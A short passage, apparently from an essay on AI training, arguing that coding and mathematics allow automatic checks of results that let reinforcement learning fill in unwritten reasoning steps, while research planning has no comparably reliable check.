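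Coding and mathematics also differ from research planning in that a program can often check the result, and this difference may matter more. With such a check, reinforcement learning can partly make up for the steps that people never wrote down, because the model runs into dead ends of its own. Nobody has an equally quick and reliable check on whether a research question was worth asking.
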